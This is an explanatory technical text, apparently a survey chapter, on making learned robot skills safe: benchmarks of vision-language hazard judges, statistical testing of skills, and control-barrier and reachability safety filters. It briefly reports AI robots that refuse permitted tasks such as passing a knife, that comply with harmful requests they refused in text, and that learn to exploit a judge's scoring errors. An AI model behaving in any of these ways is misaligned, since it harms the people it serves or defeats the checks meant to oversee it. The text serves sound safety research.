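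HomeSafe-Bench tests when models warn of danger in 438 simulated or computer-generated videos of household robots. Every video leads to something dangerous, so a model that flagged all of them would score 100% for detection. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 94%, but in 67% of the videos its warning came before the robot had started to do anything dangerous. Only 15% of the videos received its warning in the best period, after the danger became visible and while there was still time to intervene. GPT-5.1 flagged 75% of the videos and warned in the best period in 14%.

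Pu and colleagues' monitor uses a small model to watch the video at one frame per second, and raises the rate when that model flags a possible risk. Raising the rate improved the monitor's safety score only slightly, from 23.5 out of 100 at one frame per second to 25.0 at five and 24.9 at ten. The researchers did not vary the rate used before the first flag, when a hazard lasting less than a second is easiest to miss.

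Those two commercial models date from 2025, but newer ones still have trouble judging movement. Shan and colleagues gave ten leading models the camera views, the robot's state and its planned commands, and asked whether the plan was hazardous. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a balanced accuracy of 73.0%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-6 Astra had 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 63.3%. When the scene contained a knife and a hand, the models' answers depended too much on the presence of the knife and too little on where the hand was. Giving the models more information and an example of each type of hazard raised the best result to 81.0%.

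In RoboRisk, Zhu and colleagues also tested late-2026 models that controlled the arm themselves. In simulation, they recorded harm or a dangerous near miss in 9% of runs with Gemini 4 Argon, 11% with GPT-6 Astra and 61% with GPT-6 Luna. On a physical robot, the rate ranged from 15% to 77% depending on the model, but each model had only 13 runs.

A model's safe answers about danger in text do not reliably predict safe behavior when it controls a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models were nearly always safe when they read about a situation but much less so when they steered a simulated robot through it, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so this rate does not estimate how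 often it would happen in a home. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar gap for deliberate misuse. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of harmful requests in text refused none in 201 trials on a real robot.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model for robots made "significant gains" in following safety instructions and detecting people, and that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near. Hansen and Xu also tested how precisely the model could find the moment of a critical event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is enough to overfill a cup.

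### When false alarms close off useful skills

A judge can also be too cautious, and when hazards are rare, most of its alarms will be false. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability still makes 100 mistakes. Suppose 100 of those movements would be hazardous, and a judge flags 83% of hazardous movements and 14% of safe ones, as Qwen3-VL-32B did with text and images. It would catch 83 hazards and raise 1,386 false alarms, so about 94% of its alarms would be false.

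A wrong judgement does more damage when the training method enforces it more effectively. In the corridor example, the judge might always flag positions 6 to 8 even though they are a safe doorway. Under re-weighting with α = 0, walking to the far end then earns 9 instead of 12, and the robot still learns to go through. Under a strict budget, the Lagrange multiplier rises until the robot stops at 5, and it never learns any skill that needs the other room.

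Scattered false alarms can also make a budget impossible to meet. If the judge flags 10% of safe steps at random, a robot that never enters the hazard region still has an average cost of 20 in a 200-step episode. With a budget of 0.5, the multiplier would rise in every round whatever the robot did. If the judge flags some safe states less often than others, training would push the robot towards those states, even if that meant standing still.

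Real robots already show overcaution. Zhu and colleagues asked a physical arm to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to pass someone a small knife. None of the four best-performing models completed either task safely, and in many trials the arm did not begin. Two of the four, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Refusing is a reasonable response to a cleaver near a hand, but a robot that cannot pass a knife is of limited use in a kitchen. A person can overrule a monitor that refuses too often, but if false alarms suppress a skill during training, the robot needs more training to regain it.

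### Ways to narrow the gaps

Scoring sequences of states, as Yang and colleagues suggest, would help with the coffee cup, but the sequence has to be long enough to show the hazard. HomeSafe-Bench gives most of its models two seconds of video at a time, which can show that a cup is moving too fast but not that a pan was on the stove five minutes ago. For hazards that depend on earlier events, a written record of those events takes less computation to process than more video.

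A designer can also ask a language model to list possible hazards before writing any scores. Pu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro this way to plan their videos, and added injury reports from American hospitals to cover rare accidents. Chen and colleagues drew their seven categories partly from an international safety standard for care robots. Using these outside sources is a sensible precaution, because a model that overlooks a hazard when judging a scene may also leave it off a list. Qwen3-VL-32B never flagged property damage, which is one of the seven categories.

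A written list can improve a model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues gave the controlling model an explicit safety policy and had a second model check its actions against that policy. The harm rate of GPT-6 Astra in simulation fell from 11% to zero in 276 runs. They made both changes together, so the policy's share of the improvement is unknown. In skill discovery, each item on the list would need its own score or cost, and preferably its own budget.

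Human reviewers can catch hazards that are missing from the list, but they do not always agree. In HomeSafe-Bench, 238 of the 438 videos needed a second round of labelling because annotators disagreed about the type or timing of the hazard. Agreement was much higher in Shan and colleagues' data, where two reviewers judged whether recorded events had happened and agreed with 95.7% of a sample of the labels.

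Nobody can review all 14.4 million steps of a cheetah's training, so it matters which ones are sampled. Shan and colleagues had a language model review ambiguous cases, which finds wrong scores efficiently but would miss an unnamed hazard. For example, a cheetah that lands too hard still unambiguously passes the flip test. To find that kind of hazard, a person has to watch some high-scoring episodes from beginning to end.

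## Testing whether trained skills keep out of the hazard region

After training, the designer has to measure how often each skill enters the hazard region. A low average across skills is not enough, because the robot can get one by hardly moving, or because one skill can enter the hazard every time while the others avoid it.

### What to count

For forbidden areas, Yang and colleagues measured safe state coverage, which is the number of safe cells the robot visited minus the number of hazardous ones. This score can rise while the robot keeps entering the hazard, because it counts each cell once, however often the robot visits it. A robot that crosses the same hazardous cell in every episode loses one point in total. If more training lets it reach ten new safe cells, its score rises by ten, even though it still enters the hazard in every episode.

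Four other measures give a fuller picture when a tester reports them together. The first two follow the definitions of Tetteh and Fleming.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget d | A robot that stands still scores zero |
| Catastrophe rate | Share of episodes whose cost exceeds 4d | It ignores frequent short visits to the hazard |
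| Time in the hazard | Average number of steps in H per episode | One long visit looks the same as many short ones |
| Task progress | Distance travelled, stages completed or goals reached | A reckless robot may score best |

The first two depend heavily on the budget, d. With d = 25, as in Tetteh and Fleming's driving tests, a car can touch barriers for 25 steps without a violation. If the rule is "never enter H", d is 0 and a single step is a violation. A catastrophe threshold of four times the budget would also be 0, so the designer needs to set a separate one, such as ten steps in a forklift lane.

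### Cars that hardly moved

Task progress belongs on the list because no car completed any of the seven stages of FormulaOne, the racing track in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments. They ran 1,000 test episodes with policies from six training methods, four of which are shown in the table.

| Method | Average distance travelled | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no safety constraint | 5.69 | 342.0 |
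| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 85.8 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 38.9 |
| VLM-Safe-RL | 2.31 | 15.7 |

Across all six methods, average cost correlated with distance travelled (0.978). Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost on this track largely reflects less movement and is not evidence of safer driving.

The correlation overstates the link between distance and cost. It is calculated from only six averages and comes mostly from the two methods whose cars went furthest. The other four travelled similar distances, yet the highest of their average costs was 2.5 times the lowest. Across 950 single episodes, the correlation was only 0.382. PPO's cars also had about 60 units of cost per unit of distance, compared with about 7 for VLM-Safe-RL, so distance alone can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from the track, which has more barriers near the checkpoints, so only cars that get far enough meet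 them. However, a low cost is not evidence that a car can race safely if it cannot finish a stage.

One remedy is to test safety and progress together. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) count an episode as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. They ran each policy for 10,000 episodes and accepted it only if its failure rate was below 5% with 90% confidence. The policy for one simulated car missed its goal in 1.6% of episodes and exceeded its safety budget in 3.0%, so it would have passed separate tests of progress and safety. They rejected it because the combined failure rate was 4.6%, with an upper bound of 5.1%.

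Another of their cars shows why the separate figures are still worth reporting. With clean sensor readings, it always completed its task and broke the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. When GS and colleagues added noise to the readings, violations fell to 14.6%, which on its own would make the car look safer, but it failed its task 70% of the time.

### How many episodes

Suppose a robot enters the hazard with probability p in each episode. The chance that n independent episodes all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

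p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives bounds of 13.9% for 20 clean trials and 5.8% for 50. A bound of 1% takes about 300 clean episodes, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

A requirement of "no collisions" means little without the number of trials. *ROBOGATE* (2026) requires a robot arm's policy to meet five conditions at once, including at least 92% successful grasps and zero collisions. That combination is sensible, but a policy that collides in 2% of trials has a 67% chance of completing 20 trials without a collision and a 13% chance of completing 100.

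A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 9.1% for 50 episodes. For any number of violations, GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the violation rate at which there would be only a small chance, such as 5%, of seeing as few violations as were observed.

Medical researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The same questions apply to robots, because a clean record is no evidence of safety if the detector would have missed a violation, and 200-step episodes don't show what happens at step 1,000.

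The episodes also have to be independent. If the policy, simulator and starting position are all fixed, 3,000 runs repeat the same episode. GS and colleagues draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode, and reset the simulator so that nothing carries over. On a real robot, the operator can rearrange the scene before each trial, as in *Memory Without Curation* (2026). *Physical AI* warns that trials may still be correlated because they share a setup or an operator.

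The bound covers only the conditions that the tester samples, so three thousand episodes without a hazard-region entry in an empty warehouse give no bound for a full one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) makes this limit explicit by defining performance as an average over a stated range of environments, which can include different objects, lighting and positions.

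### Testing every skill

A test that averages over all skills can miss a dangerous one, as can a safety budget that does the same. If one skill in 50 always enters the hazard region and the other 49 never do, the average violation rate is 2%. A test of 50 episodes, each with a randomly chosen skill, has a 36% chance of never running the dangerous one.

The designer should therefore calculate a bound for each skill. Drug researchers can do the same for age groups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. With 60 clean episodes per skill, or 3,000 in total, each skill has a bound of about 5%. The same 3,000 episodes would give a bound of 0.1% for the average over skills, which looks better but is less useful.

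If each of the 50 bounds has 95% confidence, up to 2.5 of them could be wrong on average. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026), a paper on robots that can split and merge, points out that choosing the best-looking option then favours the bounds that are wrong. A simple fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of skills. Each skill then has an error chance of 0.1%, and the bound for a clean test becomes 6.9/n instead of 3/n. The designer needs 2.3 times as many episodes to get the same bound, but can be 95% confident in all 50 bounds at once.

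Many skill sets are continuous, so a designer cannot test every skill. Yang and colleagues, for example, used continuous skill codes with two or four dimensions. Two-dimensional codes of length 1 form a circle, which the designer can test at equal intervals. Suppose that only codes within a one-degree range lead the robot to an open stairwell. A set of 720 codes spaced half a degree apart will include at least one code in that range, whereas 1,000 random codes have a 6% chance of missing it.

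In four dimensions, the same spacing would take about 30 million codes, so random sampling is the practical way to start. Hussonnois and colleagues sampled 1,000 or 2,000 skills in their tests of HaSD. If each random code gets one episode and all n episodes are clean, the average violation rate over codes is below about 3/n, but a small range of codes could still fail every time. The designer can look for such a range by testing more codes near those that brought the robot closest to the hazard. ROBOGATE similarly concentrates its tests where success turns into failure. Targeting likely failures finds them efficiently, but the share of tests that fail then overstates the violation rate. It's often simpler to choose a limited set of codes after training and restrict the controller to them.

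The controller can start a skill anywhere, so a skill that travels ten metres east may be safe from the usual starting point but dangerous from a spot five metres further east. Some test episodes should therefore start where another skill ended.

### Comparing training methods

Testing one policy over thousands of episodes can show how safe that policy is, but not whether its training method is better than another, because the same method may produce a much safer or more dangerous policy from a different random seed. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm, so their results apply to those policies, not to the algorithms in general. In a comparison of methods, each training run counts as one observation, however many test episodes it has.

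With three runs per method, even a perfect result gives limited evidence. Six runs can be split evenly between two methods in 20 ways, so if the methods were equally good, the three safest runs would all belong to the new one by chance one time in 20. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 0.05. This limit applies to FoG's HalfCheetah experiment, which also had three runs per method. On average, METRA rolled over more than 50% of the time there, while FoG learned not to roll. A gap that large is still convincing, but three runs are far too few to establish a difference of ten percentage points. Five runs per method would lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.004.

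The choice of baseline can also reverse a result. On FormulaOne, Tetteh and Fleming measured a catastrophe rate of 8.0% for VLM-Safe-RL. Ordinary Lagrangian training had a rate of 2.5% with matching settings and 18.3% with different ones. VLM-Safe-RL therefore looks less safe than the matching baseline but safer than the other, and the matching baseline had only two runs.

### A judge that training did not use

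The score used to train the robot cannot also be used to test it, because the test would have the same errors. If CLIP misclassifies flipped cheetahs on orange floor as standing, a test that uses CLIP will miss those flips. The more the robot has learned to exploit this error, the fewer flips the test will report.

In simulation, the simulator's own record of positions, angles and contacts can serve as the ground truth. Whoever writes the test code should work from the simulator's documentation rather than copy the score function, which may contain errors. For example, if both programs read the cheetah's height instead of its angle, neither will detect a flip.

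The ground truth used for testing can also be too close to the training signal. Hussonnois and colleagues used the same formula to simulate human preferences for training and to measure how well the learned skills matched those preferences. This checks whether the robot learned what the formula rewards, but it can't reveal a hazard that the formula leaves out.

A real robot has no perfect record of its own state, but an overhead camera can track it across a marked floor, an orientation sensor can detect a flip, and a bumper can register contact. For hazards that need human judgement, two people should label the videos separately, without knowing which method trained the robot.

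### Four faults in one test pipeline

Good measures and enough episodes won't help if the test software doesn't do what the tester thinks it does. Tetteh and Fleming found four faults, none of which produced an error message, in a pipeline built on Safety-Gymnasium (a set of simulated safety tasks), OmniSafe (a library of constrained training algorithms) and MetaDrive.

1. The "held-out" driving scenarios were training scenarios. The software divided each scenario number by 10,000 and used the remainder, so test scenario 10,007 became training scenario 7. With traffic fixed, the two runs were identical. Both papers' MetaDrive catastrophe rates therefore describe roads from the training pool. Comparisons between methods survive, since all of them had the same advantage.
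2. Traffic changed at every reset. Two runs of the same policy in the same scenario differed at all 1,000 steps. Random traffic is fine for estimating an average, but it spoils a comparison that is supposed to put two policies in the same situation.
3. Replays depended on the hardware. Five replays on the original group of machines matched the recordings exactly, and none of seven on other machines did. This matters when a tester replays old episodes to film them from a new camera, because the contacts may no longer happen at the recorded steps.
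4. The logged return included CLIP's bonus. In nine racing runs, the bonus made up 99.1% to 99.8% of the total. Two methods logged returns of 21.6 and 63.9, but without the bonus they differed by less than 0.1.

Tetteh and Fleming also found that a simulator carried information over from one episode to the next, which breaks the independence that the 3/n rule requires. They now create a new simulator for every episode. One training run had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including that policy would have raised its group's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1.

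Most of these faults are easy to find. Running one scenario twice reveals uncontrolled randomness, and comparing a held-out scenario with the training scenario that has the same remainder reveals the first fault.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a four-legged warehouse robot has learned skills whose two-dimensional codes lie on a circle. The hazard region consists of all upside-down postures and a forklift lane, which has safe floor on both sides. The designer picks 50 evenly spaced codes on the circle and restricts the controller to them. The target is a violation rate below 1% for every skill, with 95% confidence that all 50 bounds hold at once.

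1. Before any testing, the designer writes down the rules. One step in the lane or upside down is a violation, and ten steps are a catastrophe. A skill makes progress if the robot travels at least three metres in most episodes.
2. The designer checks the software by placing the simulated robot in the lane, on its back, and upright after a full turn. Repeated runs should match, the test layouts should be new, and the saved policy should be the trained one.
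3. Each skill gets 688 episodes of 200 steps, the number needed for a 1% bound after the correction for 50 skills. Starting positions, floor friction and shelf layouts vary at random, and half of the episodes start where another skill ended. The total is 34,400 episodes, or 6.9 million steps, less than half of the estimated training steps for FoG's HalfCheetah.
4. The designer judges each skill separately. The table shows an invented set of results.

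| Number of skills | Violations in 688 episodes, for each skill | Makes progress? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | Yes | Keep |
| 2 | 0 | No | Reject, because the robot hardly moves |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Reject, because the rate could be as high as 1.9% |
| 1 | 688 | Yes | Reject, because it always enters the lane |

The average violation rate over all 50 skills is 2.0%, and almost all of it comes from one skill. If the designer retrains the robot to repair the rejected skills, the designer needs to retest every skill on fresh layouts, because retraining can also change the 45 good ones.

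5. The controller then does ordinary warehouse jobs with the 45 remaining skills for 3,000 simulated episodes. If all are clean, its violation rate is below about 0.1% per episode, with 95% confidence.
6. The real robot makes 60 trips across a floor where tape marks the lane and no forklifts are running. An overhead camera that the robot does not use records every entry, and the operator rearranges the shelves before each trip.

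Sixty trips without a violation would show that the simulator was not badly wrong, but they would rule out only real violation rates above about 5%. At 100 trips a day, a 5% rate would put the robot in the forklift lane five times a day on average. Even the 0.1% rate from the simulated test would put it there once every ten days.

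## Safety filters and what their guarantees depend on

Testing can estimate how often a robot enters a hazard region, such as a forklift lane, but a safety filter can keep the robot out. The filter checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces any that would lead into the region. Under certain conditions, engineers can prove that a filtered robot never enters the region, whatever actions its policy proposes. The proof assumes that the region is correct, so the robot may still enter the real hazard if a foundation model has put the region in the wrong place.

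### A speed limit that depends on distance

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states with a function h(s), which is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of the hazard region and negative inside it. In its simplest form, h is a control barrier function if the robot always has some action for which

dh/dt ≥ −k·h(s),

where k is a positive constant. (Many papers call it α, but it has nothing to do with FoG's α.) The condition limits how fast h may fall. Far from the hazard it may fall quickly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

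Suppose a robot is at distance d from a wall and moves towards it at speed v. With h = d, dh/dt is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ k·d. If k is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 3 m/s from 3 metres away, 1 m/s from 1 metre and 0.1 m/s from 10 centimetres. If the policy outputs 2 m/s towards the wall at 1 metre, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. The filter leaves an output of 0.5 m/s unchanged and allows any speed away from the wall.

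A robot that always moves at the speed limit gets closer and closer without arriving. Starting from 3 metres, it is 1.1 metres away after one second and 0.4 metres after two. Halving k halves the speed limit at every distance.

The filter generally picks the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed. Ames and colleagues prove that a robot obeying the condition stays in the safe set, provided that h is a valid barrier and the controller's output does not jump. If the robot is pushed out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition forces h to rise, which brings the robot back.

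The wall rule assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot that can brake at no more than 2 m/s² needs v²/4 metres to stop:

| Distance to the wall | Speed allowed by v ≤ d | Distance needed to stop | Highest speed from which it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 2 m/s |
| 4 m | 4 m/s | 4 m | 4 m/s |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 6.25 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 9 m | 9 m/s | 20.25 m | 6 m/s |

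At 5 metres, the rule permits a speed that makes a crash certain, so distance alone is not a valid barrier for this robot. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy in which the designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest distance that would remain if the robot started that manoeuvre now. For a robot approaching the wall, this gives h = d − v²/4.

### Working backwards from the hazard

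Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes all the states from which failure is unavoidable. PROCO looks for these states by simulation. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action can lead to such a state without breaking any rule.

Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present the computation as a game in which the robot tries to stay out of the hazard region while a disturbance, such as wind or another vehicle, acts to force it in. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the disturbance can force the robot into the region within a given time, whatever the robot does.

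The calculation uses a margin g(s), which is positive outside the hazard region and negative inside. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from s onwards. In discrete steps and without a disturbance,

V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A program starts with V = g and applies this rule repeatedly. Negative values spread backwards from the hazard region to every state that cannot avoid it. For the robot braking before the wall, the result is V = d − v²/4, the same as the barrier built from full braking, because the robot can do nothing safer than brake.

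A reachability filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged until the robot is about to enter the tube, then switches to the safest action. At 1 metre from the wall, it would allow 2 m/s and then brake hard, whereas the first barrier rule would already have slowed the robot to 1 m/s.

The computation needed to find V on a grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 31 points for each of four variables, the grid has about 920,000 cells. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve a problem of this size in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, and one with three variables in 9 milliseconds. Earlier applications typically took minutes to hours, so engineers computed the tube once and stored it. Weekly and Bayen point out that a stored tube is out of date as soon as the obstacles or the wind change.

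Their speed does not stop the grid from growing exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid for HalfCheetah's usual 17 variables would need more than 10²⁵ cells. Exact reachability therefore suits the position and speed of a wheeled robot much better than the posture of a legged one. Neural networks can approximate V for more variables, but the approximation weakens the guarantee.

### Training with a filter, then removing it

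On a humanoid, noisy sensors and limited computing power make it hard to run a filter at every step. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the filter during training in simulation and leaves it out on the real robot.

At each training step, the policy proposes a velocity v, and a short formula finds the closest velocity v_safe that satisfies the barrier condition. The simulator carries out v_safe. The program then adds a barrier term to the reward, based on what the policy had proposed:

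r_barrier = min(dh/dt + k·h, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

In the first wall example, with k = 1 and σ = 0.5, a proposal of 2 m/s at 1 metre makes the first part −2 + 1 = −1. The filter reduces the speed by 1 m/s, so the rest is e⁻⁴ − 1 = −0.98, and the total is −1.98. A proposal of 1 m/s or less incurs no penalty. The policy therefore loses reward for proposing a dangerous speed even though the filter prevents the robot from reaching it.

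Yang, Werner and colleagues compared four ways of training a simulated point to reach a goal among obstacles. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts and counted a collision as a failure.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
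| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained only with a filter did worse than a policy trained without any protection. The filtered policy could propose dangerous actions throughout training without penalty, because the filter corrected them. Anyone who plans to remove a filter after training therefore needs the reward term too.

That reward term seems to account for most of the safety that remained without the filter, since adding the filter to training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. But the filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster. When the researchers disturbed the robot's motion at random, the policy trained with both the filter and the reward term succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone.

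Removing the filter from the best policy raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The filter has a proof behind it, but some failures still occurred with it in place. This may be because the formula corrects only for the nearest obstacle or wall, and steering away from one can send the robot towards another.

The paper's theorem covers a simpler case, a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, with the filter always on. If the controller acts every Δt seconds, then after n steps

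hₙ ≥ (1 − kΔt)ⁿ·h₀ − e,

where kΔt is above 0 and at most 1, and the error e shrinks to zero as the time steps get shorter. The robot could still dip slightly into the hazard region, by at most e. The condition on kΔt matters too. With k = 1 and an update every two seconds, a robot 1 metre from the wall could set off at the permitted 1 m/s and hit the wall before the next check.

The theorem does not cover a humanoid's legs, errors in its camera, or a policy running without the filter. Such a policy has learned to propose safe actions in the situations covered in training, but nothing corrects it in other situations. Only the kind of statistical testing described earlier can show how often it fails.

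In hardware demonstrations, a Unitree G1 humanoid walked round obstacles when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its foot and stumbled. The demonstrations do not give a failure rate, and the researchers wrote both barriers by hand.

### Specifying the region in words

A safety filter can use a foundation model to locate a hazard or to set how cautiously to treat it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes filters for vision-language-action models, including one that applies semantic constraints without changing the model that controls the robot.

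In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let a person add to the hazard region while the robot is moving, for example by saying, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape." A vision-language model draws a box around that area in the camera image, and the program uses a depth sensor to convert the box into a patch of floor. It then adds the patch to the robot's hazard map and recomputes the reachability filter, starting from the previous solution to save time.

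Of the methods compared in two simulated homes and one test on a real wheeled robot, only this one avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas described in words. A planner with the same language input but no filter failed every time. The real robot took 26 seconds to go around the taped area, compared with 18 seconds to cut through it.

The size of the mapped region depended on the wording. For an exercise corner, "floormat and weights" produced a region 0.83 times the true area, so at least 17% of the corner was missing from the map. "Exercise station" produced a region 4.04 times the true area, which covered most of the room. Santos and colleagues found that the missing parts, which were mostly far from the robot, had little effect on its behaviour.

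The timing of commands also mattered. In one test, the update took about three seconds, during which the robot could travel up to three metres. The robot could avoid the area completely if the command came after six or nine seconds, but not if it came after twelve. The filter could then only get the robot out as quickly as possible.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, try to avoid making a new map for each instruction. They train one network to estimate the reachability value of an action from camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". If the estimate is too low, the filter searches for a similar action with a higher estimate.

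In 50 test scenes, the filter reduced the collision rate from 76% to 46% when a robot arm moved a block, and from 84% to 72% when it wiped a table. With the filter, however, the arm placed the block in 40% of scenes instead of all of them, and wiped away 6% of the dirt instead of 62%.

A second test checked whether the filter distinguished a forbidden object from a permitted one. The arm moved toward each in turn, so a good filter would give a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second.

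| Task and objects | Hit the forbidden object | Touched the permitted object |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, objects seen in training | 26% | 74% |
| Moving a block, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, objects seen in training | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

With new objects, the violation rate doubled in the first task, and the arm hit the forbidden object almost as often as it touched the permitted one. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter guarantees nothing. Poor vision only partly explains the failures, because a version given the exact positions of all objects still collided in 46% of the block-moving scenes.

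For training, the researchers defined violations by distances in the simulator. They had also tested eleven vision-language models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations, and two models labeled every image safe. A filter trained on such labels would learn to permit many violations.

*Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) gives the vision-language model a smaller role. In its system, AlphaAdj, sensors locate the obstacles and a barrier function keeps the robot away from them. The model takes the camera image and outputs a rating from 0 to 1 for how strongly the robot should give way. A higher rating lowers k, which makes the robot more cautious.

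The model rated a cardboard box 0.357 and a person 0.513. With the most permissive settings, Chen and Chandra's formula converts these ratings to k values of about 0.43 and 0.26, so the robot may approach the person at only 60% of the speed allowed for the box from the same position. In simulation, the robot left 0.4 metres more clearance when passing a person than when passing an object of the same size. The extra room helped it avoid moving people. With the same filter but without the model's ratings, the robot collided with people crossing at 0.7 to 0.9 m/s, while with AlphaAdj it avoided them at speeds up to 0.85 m/s.

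Those collisions are consistent with the barrier theorem because the barrier formula has no term for an obstacle's own movement. The filter therefore treats a walking person as stationary.

Each rating takes 0.158 seconds on average, while the controller acts every 0.0167 seconds, so the filter uses the latest rating until a new one arrives. It discards any rating older than 1.8 seconds. A limit based on distance and speed caps k regardless of the model's rating. A wrong rating can remove the robot's extra clearance, but not the barrier around an obstacle that the sensors have detected.

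### Where a model's error enters the proof

If the filter's hazard region contains the real one, and the model of the robot's motion and the state estimate are correct, a robot that starts outside the filter's region is guaranteed to stay outside it. *Physical AI* adds that an allowed action must always exist and that the filter must find it in time. The motion model and state estimate can be slightly wrong if the filter allows for errors of that size.

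Suppose the wall sensor overestimates distance by 0.2 metres. When the robot touches the wall, the filter calculates a distance of 0.2 metres and permits a speed of 0.2 m/s. If the designer knows the largest possible error, subtracting it from every reading restores the guarantee.

A hazard missing from the map is harder to deal with. The theorem proves that the robot never enters the hazard region in the filter's map. This guarantees that the robot avoids the real hazards only if the mapped region covers all of them. If a vision-language model fails to detect a coffee spill, the spill is missing from the map, and the filter lets the robot drive through it even though every condition in the proof is satisfied.

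Better control theory cannot fix this, because the equations take Ĥ as given and contain no information about the spill. If the model misses the hazard in 5% of scenes and the control assumptions fail in 0.1%, the best general upper bound on the robot's chance of entering H is 5.1%. A perfect controller would lower that bound only to 5%. *Physical AI* makes the same point about rules written in formal logic, where a program can verify a plan exactly and still misidentify the objects the rule refers to.

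Widening each mapped region helps with small boundary errors but not with objects the model has missed. Santos and colleagues suggest calibrating the vision-language model, which means measuring its errors on known scenes and setting its threshold to keep misses below a chosen rate. The guarantee would then be probabilistic and would hold only for scenes like those used for calibration.

A region four times too large can block the only route to the goal. It can also appear around a moving robot and leave it with no action that satisfies the filter. Stopping is not always safe, since a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

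### Compared with changing the reward

| | Reward guidance (FoG) | Filter in training only (CBF-RL) | Filter on the running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer needs | A score for each state | A barrier and a simple motion model | The same, plus accurate state estimates while the robot runs |
| Computing cost | About 1.5 times METRA's training time with CLIP | A short formula per training step | A check at every control step, and a costly grid if it uses exact reachability |
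| Hazard added after training | Needs retraining | Needs retraining, unless the policy can sense it | Needs an updated map |
| Guarantee for the running robot | None | None | Conditional |

In the corridor example, a filter would block the step from position 5 to position 6. The robot could not earn reward by crossing the hazard region or by looping at its edge, and the designer would have no penalty to tune. Limits on expected cost also remove the need to tune a penalty, but they constrain only the average cost, while a filter checks every action.

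A filter also applies to every skill, because it checks actions regardless of which skill code produced them. If one code in 50 always sends the robot toward the forklift lane, the filter stops the robot at the lane's edge, even if nobody tested that code. The skill may then be useless, but it can no longer drive the robot into the lane.

This protection depends on the motion model, not on the policy's training. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s², a robot moving at 4 m/s needs 8 metres to stop, so that speed is no longer safe at 4 metres from the wall. The designer can assume wet-floor braking everywhere, which lowers the speed limit at that distance to 2.8 m/s. A learned policy has no equivalent setting, and its behaviour on a wet floor depends on whether its training included one.

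For forbidden places, a filter applied while the robot operates is the better safeguard, because a few numbers describe the robot's position and speed, and an engineer can measure how it brakes. Filtering postures is much harder. FoG's flip test detects a cheetah that is already upside down, but a filter would have to calculate whether a tipping cheetah can still recover, which depends on all its joints and on which feet touch the ground. Reward guidance doesn't require this calculation, so it is more practical for postures, although it offers no guarantee.
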